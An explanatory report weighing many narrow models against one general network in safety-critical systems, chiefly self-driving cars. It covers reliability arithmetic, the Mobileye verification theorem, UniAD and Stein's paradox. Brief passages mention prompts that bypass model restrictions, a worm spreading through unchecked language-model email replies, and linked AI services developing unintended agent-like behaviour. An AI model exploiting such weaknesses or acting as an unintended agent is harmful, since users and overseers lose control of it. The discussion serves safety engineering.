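# Many Narrow AI Models or One General Model in Safety-Critical Systems

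## What is being compared, and how reliability is calculated

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a driverless car or software that reads medical scans. Learned models now do much of the work in these systems. They are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules an engineer wrote. The system's builders have to decide whether to divide that work among several models that each do a small job or give all of it to one model.

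Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. In one design, four models handle the situation in sequence. A detection model turns the camera images into a list of objects: a cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second. A prediction model uses the list to forecast where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. A planning model uses the forecast to choose a path for the car, which may mean staying behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane clears. A control model turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the other design, a single network takes in the camera images and outputs steering and acceleration, and it need not form a list of objects internally. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the chain of subsystems as the dominant design of the past two decades and the single network as the design the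 industry is now moving toward.

Each of the four models in the chain is a module, which is a part of a system with a stated job, inputs and outputs. Engineers can train a module or write it by hand. Modules form a pipeline when the output of one is the input of the next. What one module passes to another, such as the list of objects with positions and speeds, is an interface. End-to-end training means training one network from raw input to final output. The training procedure measures the error in the final output, such as the steering, and adjusts every part of the network to reduce it. A detection model trained on its own is adjusted only for how well it detects objects, whether or not the ones it misses would have affected the driving.

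### Split or whole, narrow or general

People comparing these designs often conflate two distinctions: whether several models split the task or one model handles all of it, and whether a model is narrow or general. A narrow model is trained for one well-defined task, such as finding lane markings. A general model is trained on many tasks, or on a whole task at once, and is meant to work in new settings.

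A split system can consist of general models. In teams of language-model agents, for example, copies of the same model often each get one job, so that one copy drafts a plan and another carries it out. A single model can also take on a whole task and still be very narrow. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes one of the oldest driving networks, a small network trained to steer a converted van. It took input from a coarse camera image and a laser range finder, and its output was a direction of travel. It had just 29 hidden units, the simple computing elements between a network's input and output. After training on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods of a university campus. The network did end-to-end driving, but it could only follow a road. It did not stop for obstacles, and Pomerleau reported that at a fork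 it often swung between the two branches.

Neither approach is new. Another group at the same university had already driven that path using hand-built image processing, with similar accuracy and at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. Pomerleau argued for the network mostly because it saved labour. Once he had a program to generate the road pictures, training took half an hour, whereas the conventional software had taken many months to develop and tune.

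Today's single networks are far more general, but to different degrees. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini, which handles images and text of all kinds. EMMA takes camera images and written context, such as a command to turn left, and outputs the points the car should pass through next. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the British company Wayve trains one large model for the entire driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Wayve's model counts as general because it is meant to carry over to new places, though it is still narrow in purpose because it only drives.

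### Four designs on a scale

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) sorts driving systems into modular, end-to-end and hybrid. The hybrid class is too broad for questions of safety because it includes both training modules together and adding a watchdog to monitor a network, which are quite different measures. A scale of four designs separates them.

Separately trained modules are at one end of the range. Each has its own training data and its own measure of success. In principle, engineers can replace one without changing the others, but this is less true of learned modules, because changing one can alter how well the others work. This dependence is called entanglement. For example, a planner tuned to one detector's typical mistakes may get worse when that detector is replaced with a better one.

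Modules trained jointly keep their separate jobs but share a training signal, so an error in the final plan also adjusts the detector. The best-known example is UniAD, a research system from 2023 with parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the quality of the plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, treat it as a turning point. They also observe that many systems called "end-to-end" now have inner structure of this kind, so the label alone no longer means that nothing lies between camera and steering. According to their survey, some intermediate outputs exist only during training, as an aid to learning, while others remain visible when the car is on the road. This difference matters a good deal for safety, because nobody can monitor an object list that the system no longer produces.

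A single network has no specified internal interfaces. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as the first commercial example, in which one neural network replaced everything between camera input and the car's controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written code. Some single networks output steering and throttle commands directly, while others output a trajectory, the path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. Guan and colleagues point out that a trajectory is easier to inspect because software can check whether it would hit something or leave the road before the car moves.

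That possibility leads to the last design, a general model with a separate checker, which is a module that inspects each proposed output and can block or replace it. After a block, the system needs a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm, such as a controlled stop. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, has an independent onboard validation layer, itself built with AI, that monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes.

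Waymo's cars also show that designs don't all fit neatly along a single scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a main model whose components exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers learned in training that have no fixed human meaning. The training signal runs through the whole model, as in joint training, but the model also outputs objects and road elements in readable form, which Waymo uses for its safety checks. The car therefore combines joint training with a checker, and engineers could add a checker to any of the other designs too. Guan and colleagues suggest that engineers repeatedly have to decide where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. This describes the engineers' choice better than "modular or end-to-end" does.

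### Chains and spares

The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a specified time under stated conditions. The conditions matter when the item is a learned model, because a reliability figure measured on dry streets in daylight cannot be used to predict how the model will perform in snow at night. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, weather or scanners, for which its makers designed it and obtained approval.

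Suppose that a system works only if every one of its parts works. Engineers say that such parts are in series. If the parts also fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, the reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Five parts at 99% give 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. Five parts at 99.9% give 99.5%. The loss grows quickly with the number of parts:

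| Parts in series | Each part 99% | Each part 99.9% | Each part 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

When failures are rare, a system's failure probability is roughly the sum of its parts' failure probabilities, so a system of five parts that each fail 1% of the time fails a little under 5% of the time. For a five-part system to reach 99.9% reliability, each part must be about 99.98% reliable, or fail about once in 5,000 times.

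The product rule is called Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of the field. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite their high-quality parts, and that Lusser, brought in as a consultant, derived the rule from this problem. The Department of Defense instead credits the underlying idea to Eric Pieruschka. In both accounts, the engineers' problem was that a missile made of many good parts was still unreliable.

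The table does not show that using fewer models is more reliable. A single network counts as one part, but the rule does not imply that this part is 99% reliable. The network has to do the whole job, which is presumably harder than any fifth of it. A fair comparison is between the product of the modules' reliabilities and the measured reliability of the network. If the network handles 99% of situations correctly, five equally reliable modules beat it only when each exceeds about 99.8%. The rule also treats every module's error as a system failure, although a later module will sometimes catch it.

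In a bare pipeline, each module is a single-point failure, meaning that the whole system fails if that module does, because nothing else can do its job. The same is true of a single network. The classic remedy is redundancy, which means having two or more parts that can do the same job, so the system still works if one fails. If redundant parts fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two parts that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in 1,000,000. A common-cause failure, in which one event makes several parts fail at the same time (fog in front of two cameras, for instance), can raise that probability close to one in 1,000.

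The calculation for a pair also assumes that the system can identify which part has failed. This is easy with a dead battery, but not when one detector reports a pedestrian and the other reports an empty road. A third detector allows a vote. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page from the US standards institute's handbook, covers the general case of a system with n identical parts that needs at least r of them to work. For two out of three, with the same one-in-1,000 parts and independent failures, the system fails about three times in a million. That is three times as often as the ideal pair, but the system can settle disagreements between detectors.

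For equipment that runs for long periods and gets repaired, engineers tend to quote the mean time between failures, which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours with five failures has a mean time between failures of 2,000 hours. The same calculation works with kilometres. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the failure rates of parts in series add, so five modules in series, each with a mean of 1,000 hours, make a system with a mean of 200 hours. A system with a constant failure rate has only about a 37% chance of running for its full mean time without a failure, so the mean is not a guaranteed lifetime.

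Engineers developed these measures for hardware, but software does not wear out the way hardware does. A learned model fails when it receives an input that it handles badly, so its mean time between failures depends on how often such inputs occur. The same driving software can have a much shorter mean time between failures downtown than in a quiet suburb.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

These calculations count failures, which engineers define more narrowly than accidents. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a component failure as a component's failure to perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore meet its requirements every time and still hurt people if the requirements leave out something needed for safety.

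Something similar happened in Florida in May 2016, when a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died because the car did not detect a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined the automatic emergency braking and Autopilot and found no defects and no incidents in which they had failed to perform as designed. Manufacturers had designed emergency braking of that generation to prevent rear-end collisions, not to work reliably when another vehicle crossed the car's path. Autopilot required the driver's full attention, so the design left the driver responsible for responding to crossing vehicles. The braking system was therefore reliable by the engineering definition, even though it did not prevent the crash.

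The gap can also lie between parts. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost during its descent. Its landing legs normally produced brief spurious signals as they unfolded. As its requirements specified, the onboard software treated these signals as a touchdown, and it shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the loss, and a calculation by Lusser's law would have shown no problem. Any interface in a pipeline can contain such a mismatch. A single network has no specified inner parts to mismatch, but it also has no written interfaces for engineers to check, and the requirements for the whole network can be as incomplete as those for emergency braking were.

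A system can also be safe without being reliable. A driverless taxi that pulls over whenever its checker flags a problem will strand passengers and miss appointments. It is unreliable as transport, but it may still be safe if stopping puts it in a safe state, which is often not the case on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

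## The case for many narrow models

Lusser's law counts against long chains, because every added module is another way to fail. People who favour narrow models accept this. Their most developed argument is that, with the same amount of data, engineers can establish a much lower failure rate for a system made of parts than for a single network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) stated this argument as a theorem in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both were at Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers.

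### Bounding the risk of a missed vehicle

Suppose a single network may fail on at most a fraction ε of driving scenes, and engineers want to know whether it meets that limit or fails twice as often. A network with a failure rate of 2ε fails once every 1/(2ε) scenes on average. If the engineers test far fewer scenes than that, they will probably see no failures in either case, so they can't tell whether the network meets the limit. The number of test scenes therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. If ε is one in a billion, checking the network takes something like a billion scenes, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training it to take several orders of magnitude more.

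Their alternative is to break a failure down into the events that must coincide to cause it. A car that hits a vehicle it never detected needs two things to go wrong at once. The detector must miss a vehicle (call this z₁), and that vehicle must be in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead (z₂). The probability of both is

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂)

where P(z₁ | z₂) is the probability of a miss when the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Engineers would need a great many dangerous scenes to measure that. Misses anywhere in the image are much easier to count, because most images of traffic contain vehicles that pose no threat. The proof therefore assumes that a vehicle in a dangerous position is no harder to detect than vehicles in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give two reasons: dangerous vehicles are close, and rare types of vehicle appear more often at the roadside than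 right in front of the car. On this assumption the joint probability is at most P(z₁) × P(z₂), and engineers can measure each factor separately.

A definition then loosens the assumption. Event A is *c-approximately independent* of event B if

P(A | B) ≤ c × P(A)

In words, B makes A at most c times as likely. With c = 1.1, a miss is at most 10% more likely when the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If a failure needs n events, and each is c-approximately independent of the ones before it, then

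P(failure) ≤ cⁿ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(zₙ)

In the paper's example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c = 1.1, so the bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. One way to add another event is to install a second detector that uses radar instead of a camera, since both detectors must then miss the same vehicle.

Test data only give estimates of these probabilities, so the last step allows for error. If an event never occurs in m examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its probability is at most 4 × ln(1/δ) / m. For a million examples and 95% confidence, that is about one in 83,000, and by this formula a direct test of the whole system cannot establish a smaller bound. If three events never occurred in the same million examples, each has a probability of at most about one in 61,000. This figure is slightly looser because all three estimates must hold at once.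 With c = 1.1, the probability that the three events coincide is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far below 1/m even though no one has observed the failure.

This multiplication applies to redundant parts, and it works only where several things must go wrong together to cause a failure. Across different safety functions, such as avoiding vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, the probabilities still add up, as they do for parts in series. In the theorem's final form, the system's failure probability is therefore at most twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails even though every module works. This bound holds if all the modules work simultaneously at least half the time.

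The result depends on two assumptions, near-independence and the idea that danger makes detection easier. The data that suffice for the bound can't confirm near-independence, because engineers need many examples of B to estimate how often A occurs given B. If B has a probability of one in a million, a million examples contain about one case of it. Suppose a camera and a radar detector each miss one vehicle in a million, but the radar also misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses. Then c is 100,000, and they fail together once in ten million cases, instead of the once in a trillion that independence would imply. The Florida crash of 2016 fits poorly with the second assumption, because the trailer that the car missed was directly in its path.

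The other assumption is that the system almost never fails when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe such failures as beyond the designer's control and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But the Mars Polar Lander was also lost while every module worked, and its designers could have prevented the loss.

### Bias, variance and a concession

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) made a broader argument in *Autonomous decisions*, a post on Mobileye's blog. They started from the standard division of a learned model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains, however much data the model gets, because its form can't fully represent reality. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the training examples too closely and then doing badly on new ones. Restricting a model's form tends to lower its variance but risks more bias.

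A pipeline is a restriction of this kind. Its planner receives only a description of the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car. If a pedestrian's glance towards the road matters but the description doesn't include it, the planner can't use it, and more data won't help. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit this bias but argue that each module needs exponentially less data than a single network would. A single network avoids this bias, but its builders need huge amounts of driving data to reduce its variance. Mobileye's target with carmakers is a mean of 10 million hours between failures, so success depends on very rare situations, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that nobody knows how these are distributed.

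According to the post, a single network also has bias, because it must fit on the car's computer. The post cites Waymo as proof that an engineered system can have little bias. That example is now weaker, at least as support for separately trained modules, because Waymo's main model is now jointly trained.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz make a larger concession about networks with two outputs, one for the controls and one for the detected objects. They count such a network as end-to-end and agree that the second output reduces the data it needs. Suppose an unusual farm vehicle is standing on the verge. It doesn't affect how the car should steer, so a network trained only on steering learns nothing from it. A network also trained to detect objects does learn from it, and is better prepared to meet the same vehicle in its lane. Much of the reduction in data therefore seems to come from labelled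 intermediate answers, which don't require separate models. The 2016 bound is harder to apply to a two-output network, because the planner in a pipeline acts on the object list, while a two-output network can list the vehicle correctly and still steer into it.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also defend hand-written code. Builders of single networks still write code to prepare the training data, for instance to remove drivers who roll through stop signs, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think bugs may be harder to find in that code than in the driving software. They would use an exact method instead of learning wherever one exists. For example, a chatbot does better to call a calculator than to learn long multiplication from examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models in business software, proposes a similar division, in which small models extract the relevant facts and a fixed procedure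 works out the answer.

### What training experiments found

Some older work on neural networks supported the position more directly. A network learns by following gradients, which measure how a small change to each of its internal numbers, or weights, would affect the final error. In a long system, the gradients have to pass through every part, including parts that don't work yet.

In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) stacked copies of a tiny module with 94 weights, each meant to reproduce whichever of ten inputs it received. One module learned this easily. Each additional module made training take roughly ten times longer, and with five modules, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within a billion gradient computations. Glasmachers then put the same modules on top of a network that read handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With one module added, accuracy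 was nearly 99% but training took much longer. With four, the system learned nothing. Training the modules one at a time avoided the problem in principle, but Glasmachers had no general method for doing so.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah found a similar breakdown in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) and explained it. They gave a network several small images, each containing one sloping line, and trained it to predict whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When trained only on the final answer, the network succeeded with one or two images but failed with three, even after 20,000 training steps. When also trained on the slope of each line, it reached a good solution within 2,500 steps. Their analysis showed that the useful signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows.

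Both versions of that experiment used the same network structure, so the gain came from the extra labels. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that a single network trained to write out intermediate answers before the final one can learn tasks that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient method can learn from final answers alone. Language models that write out their working rely on the same principle. Wies and colleagues also describe the 2016 theorem as a result about verification. That is a fair reading, because the theorem concerns how much data engineers need to establish a low failure rate and doesn't show that a modular system fails less often.

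These results are mainly of historical interest, because the researchers chose problems that would expose a weakness in training, and single networks have since learned to drive on public roads. A toy experiment from July 2026 suggests that splitting a task still helps when data are scarce. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) compared a single network with a pipeline on computing the last digit of a × b + c × d, using 160 training examples. The single network failed in all ten runs, while the pipeline succeeded in four of ten runs under one training setting and in all ten under another. Much of this success was memorisation. The adding module receives only pairs of digits, and a small training set covers many of the 100 possible pairs. In one run the pipeline scored 97% on pairs that the adder was trained on and 10% on the rest, which is about what guessing would achieve. A narrow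 task is easier to cover with data, but a narrow model can still fail on inputs just outside that data.

Narrow models can also work side by side, with a gate that sends each input to the right specialist. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proves that such a system beats one model trained on everything if the tasks differ enough relative to how hard each one is. The single model has to compromise between dissimilar tasks, while their differences make it easier for the gate to tell them apart. This design suits a hospital with several kinds of scan better than a car, where the planner can't start without the detector's output.

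### Modules that engineers can specify

The other part of the case comes from ordinary software engineering. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) emphasizes specification most, meaning a precise statement of what a module does well and what it can't do safely. Given a specification, a team can test a module, and sometimes prove it correct, without the rest of the system. The paper's example is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any file. Because it does only this, cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and most modern software depends on it.

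A specification also shows what access a module needs. Under the principle of least privilege, the module gets that access and no more. A model that reads scans needs the scan and a processor, but not the internet or a keyboard. If the model is faulty or an attacker takes control of it, it can damage only what it can reach. This protection fails if later modules trust its output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a worm that spreads through email systems that send a language model's replies unchecked. Clear interfaces also let engineers keep several versions of a module, built in different ways, so that one can replace another. Entanglement makes these swaps harder when the modules are learned.

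El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general models have a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can try to interfere. General models tend to accept longer inputs, which leave more room for prompts that bypass the model's restrictions. They are also trained on more varied data, much of it from the web, where planted examples are harder to spot. This argument applies to a driving model built on a web-trained language model such as Gemini, but much less to a network trained only on a company's own recordings. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general when outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, so by their definition a single network that only drives is specialised.

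One statistical objection to using many narrow models comes from Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more separate quantities, a method that pools all the data has a lower total expected error than separate estimates. Advocates of narrow models reply that pooling can take much more computing power and assumes all the data are safe to learn from. They don't dispute the gain in accuracy, which a hospital or carmaker with clean data would care about most.

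El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to specify. Some, such as translation, are too complex because a formal specification might run to more than a million lines of code. For others, such as moderating online content, people can't agree on what the specification should be. They propose specifying who decides and by what procedure, as a constitution does for laws. In driving, some modules are harder to specify than others. "Report every vehicle within 100 metres" is easy to write down and test, while "merge considerately" is not, so the argument supports a separate detector better than a separate planner.

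### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied the same engineering approach to AI far more capable than people. Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, in place of the single self-improving agent with its own goals that writers on the risks of such AI had often pictured. A translation service might need a lot of knowledge about history and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another. The collection could still be fully general, because one of its services would be to develop new services.

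The claimed safety benefits of using many narrow models are the same as those of modular design, but on a larger scale. Developers could test components separately, restrict the information each receives, and have independently built systems check one another's proposals. They could do this even if they didn't understand how a component worked.

One reply is that connected services can themselves amount to an agent. Drexler grants much of this, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Commenting on Shah (2019), a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the researcher Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't simply build an agent by "cobbling together" services. Drexler thinks there would be little to gain, since the services could already do whatever the agent could.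 This weakens the motive, but people could still build such agents, and Drexler himself expects them to unless someone actively prevents it.

The other reply is that competition favours integration. Shah expected services to arrive first but thought a single agent trained end to end would outperform them at most tasks, as end-to-end training had already done in vision and language. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was also sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions after several conversations with him. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the objection that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something competitive.

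Events have supported one criticism of Drexler's CAIS proposal. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that the proposal neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The proposal had left the impression that each task would get a model trained from scratch. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler restated the idea to include large language models and still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Developers can therefore divide work among services without training a narrow model for each one. But if the services are all copies of one general model, they share its blind spots, which makes them much less useful as checks on one another.

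### Two products called compound AI

Companies that build driving systems are also drawn towards integration. Mobileye and General Motors both call their designs "compound AI", but the designs differ considerably. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with engineers developing each layer independently. Cameras, radar and lidar overlap so that one can compensate for another, and fixed rules encode basic safety principles so that the system doesn't have to learn them. Mobileye describes the whole system as a blend with end-to-end learning, but its design is closer to a set of narrow models than General Motors' is.

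GM's version is closer to joint training with a checker. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, describes in *Compound AI* (2026) a shared network that learns from the quality of the final trajectory. The network also outputs tracked objects and maps that people can read, and guardrails check each trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM intends to base its whole range on this one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. Agarwal writes that modular designs need little data and are easy to validate but extend poorly to new places, while pure end-to-end designs have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

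Both companies are describing products they sell or plan to sell, and neither post gives failure rates. The posts are good evidence of what the engineers chose to build, but only weak evidence that it is safer. GM's choice is still informative because the company keeps readable outputs so that engineers can validate the system, and relies on the shared network to handle new places.

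## The case for one general model

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that a pipeline's planner can't use anything the object list leaves out. People who favour a general model think losing this information matters more than the extra data a single network needs. They also argue that training modules separately optimises them for the wrong objectives, and that a model often learns related tasks better together than apart.

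### What an object list leaves out

A typical object list has one row for a pedestrian standing at the kerb: pedestrian, 15 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right, speed zero, and the dimensions of a box around her. The row is the same whether she is reading her phone with her back to the road or has just looked over her shoulder and leaned towards it. The planner computes the car's path from this row, so the path is also the same.

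A better planner wouldn't help. Suppose that 100 pedestrians produce this same row, that ten of them step into the road, and that only those ten glance at the traffic first. A planner with access to the images can learn to brake for the ten. A planner with only the row has no basis for braking for some and not others. Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality:

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y)

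Here W is what the pedestrian is about to do, Y is the row, and Z is anything a later module computes from Y alone. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Later modules can therefore lose information about her intentions but never add any. The next few rows will show her moving, but by then it will be too late for the car to slow down gently.

A worker directing traffic at roadworks is a harder case. A raised palm and a beckoning arm call for opposite actions, but both produce the same row, "pedestrian, in lane, speed zero". Engineers can add a field for gestures, but they will then need another for a police officer sending a particular car down a side street, and another for a driver waving someone else ahead. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving: "There's a lot of richness that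 is very hard to engineer."

One remedy is to learn the contents of the row during training. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's 2024 research system MoST still divides the scene into objects but represents each one as a learned list of numbers. For a pedestrian, those numbers might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. Lost information is therefore a stronger argument against narrow, hand-written interfaces than against modules in general, although engineers can't read a learned interface the way they read an object list.

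A single network also discards information, since it reduces millions of pixels to one path, but training determines what it discards. This is an advantage only if the training data contain enough of the cases that matter. A network trained on few examples of traffic workers may discard the gesture, just as the object list did.

### Training for the final plan

A detection team usually scores its model on all the objects in its test images, so missing a van parked across the street counts as much as missing a cyclist in the car's lane. Suppose detector A misses 2% of all objects and 2% of those in the car's path, while detector B misses 3% of all objects but only 1% of those in the path. The team would choose A, although B is safer. Engineers could give more weight to objects in the path, but they would have to guess the weights. Joint training avoids this guesswork because it weights each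 missed object by how much the miss worsens the car's plan.

Separately trained modules also learn from different inputs than they receive in use. According to the supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, teams typically develop the forecasting module on its own, using correct boxes drawn by human annotators. On the road, the module receives imperfect boxes from a detector.

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a system that keeps the familiar stages but replaces the object list with queries (learned lists of numbers). UniAD first combines the images from several cameras into a grid of features covering the area around the car, seen from above. A tracking stage keeps one query for each road user and updates it from the grid, and a mapping stage does the same for lanes and crossings. A forecasting stage uses both sets of queries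 to predict several possible paths for each road user. Another stage predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planner starts from a query that represents the car itself, adds the navigation command, such as "turn left", and outputs the points the car should pass through.

Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping stages first, because this proved more stable, and then trained all the stages together. In joint training, if the detector places a car half a metre too far left, the forecast starts there and needs an impossible swerve to match the car's true path. They therefore adjusted the target paths during training so that a real vehicle could follow them from the detected position.

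They then trained versions with different stages included and tested them on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives:

| Version of the network | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks on shared features, none feeding another | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and forecasting feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
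| The same, plus predicted occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The full system had a 44% lower collision rate than planning alone. Sharing features without connecting the stages gave the worst result, so the benefit came from how the tasks fed into the plan. The full system could also sometimes plan a reasonable path when its tracker had missed an object, which a planner that relies on an object list can't do.

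These figures are weaker evidence for joint training than they look. None of the four versions is a pipeline of separately trained modules, which is the design the paper argues against. Some of the last improvement probably comes from a hand-designed step that moves the finished path away from areas the network predicts will be occupied. In a separate test, this step cut collisions at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%. *UniTeD* (2026) compares the designs more directly. Its unified version of perception and planning scored 2.8 points higher than its separate version on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings.

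The larger weakness is the test itself. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's evaluation was open-loop. In an open-loop test, the network plans a path for a recorded scene and evaluators compare it with what the human driver did. The planned path never moves the car, so small errors can't build up. A comparison in *Divide and Merge* (Shen, Taş and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network unfit to drive can score well on such a test. A simple network called AD-MLP, which takes in only the car's own recent motion and no camera images, planned paths that were on average 0.22 metres from the human path. UniAD averaged 0.78 metres, and its collision rate was also slightly higher.

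### What came after UniAD

Later systems changed almost every part of the design. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the main steps. VAD represented the scene with vectors instead of dense grids, which made it much faster. PARA-Drive ran the tasks in parallel instead of one after another. VADv2 learned probabilities for a large set of possible manoeuvres, which helps when a car could pass an obstacle on either side, since averaging the two paths would take it into the obstacle. DiffusionDrive generated paths by refining random noise, the method behind many image generators.

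Another system dropped most of UniAD's structure and does not need the hand-labelled 3D boxes that UniAD's tracking stage requires. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, against 0.71% for UniAD, with a network that runs more than three times as fast. That result supports the simpler networks that Tesla and Wayve favour, but it too comes from an open-loop test. The system also beat VAD by 41 points in a closed-loop simulation, where the network's decisions do move the car.

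*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the training goal matters more in closed-loop driving than the arrangement of the stages. Replacing UniAD's planner with a new one raised its driving score by 28.5 points on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation benchmark. The new planner learns the path by imitating human-like driving but doesn't imitate speed. It rates a set of possible speeds on whether the car would keep clear of other road users and could stop in time for red lights and stop signs. If no speed passes every test, the car brakes.

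This planner also restores some of the separation that joint training removed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues block the training signal for speed from reaching the part that learns the path, and give each safety rating only the information it needs. UniAD's successors have therefore not moved steadily towards one undivided network. They also share a weakness in complex and rare scenes, where *AutoMoT* (2026) observes that conventional end-to-end models still struggle. UniAD itself failed mainly in such scenes, such as those with large trucks and trailers. Tesla's car in Florida also failed to detect a trailer.

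### Stein's paradox and its limit

Stein's paradox, the statistical argument for pooling data, holds even if the quantities being estimated have nothing to do with one another. Given p measurements x₁ to x_p, where p is at least three and each has normally distributed noise of variance σ², shrinking them all towards zero gives a lower total expected squared error than taking them at face value:

new estimate of quantity i = xᵢ × (1 − (p − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + x_p²))

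Suppose engineers want to correct the distances that a detector reports for ten types of vehicle. They measure the detector's average error for each type in a short test, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of one metre. For nine types the true error is zero. For articulated lorries the detector reports distances 4 metres too long. If the engineers correct each type by subtracting its measured error, the expected squared error is 1 for each type and 10 in total.

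The squares of ten such measurements add up to 26 on average, which gives a shrinkage factor of 1 − 8/26, or about 0.69. A measured error of 0.5 metres for vans becomes 0.35, which is closer to the true value of zero. The total expected squared error falls from 10 to 7.2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that the gains from training large models on all sorts of data may be an example of the same effect.

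The guarantee covers only the total error. In this example, the expected squared error for each of the nine ordinary types falls from 1 to 0.47, while for lorries it rises from 1 to 2.9. Shrinkage turns a measured error of 4 metres into an estimate of about 2.8, so the car would correct too little and still treat lorries as more than a metre further away than they are. Shrinkage does the most harm to the quantity that differs most from the rest, which in a safety-critical system may well be the rare and dangerous one. Statisticians can limit how far any single estimate moves, but this gives up part of the overall gain.

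### When tasks get in each other's way

Neural networks can show the same pattern, although they don't use Stein's formula. Training on one task can make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) found it in the published results of YOLOP, a driving network that detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines. Joint training lowered every measure except the share of real vehicles detected, compared with training for each task alone.

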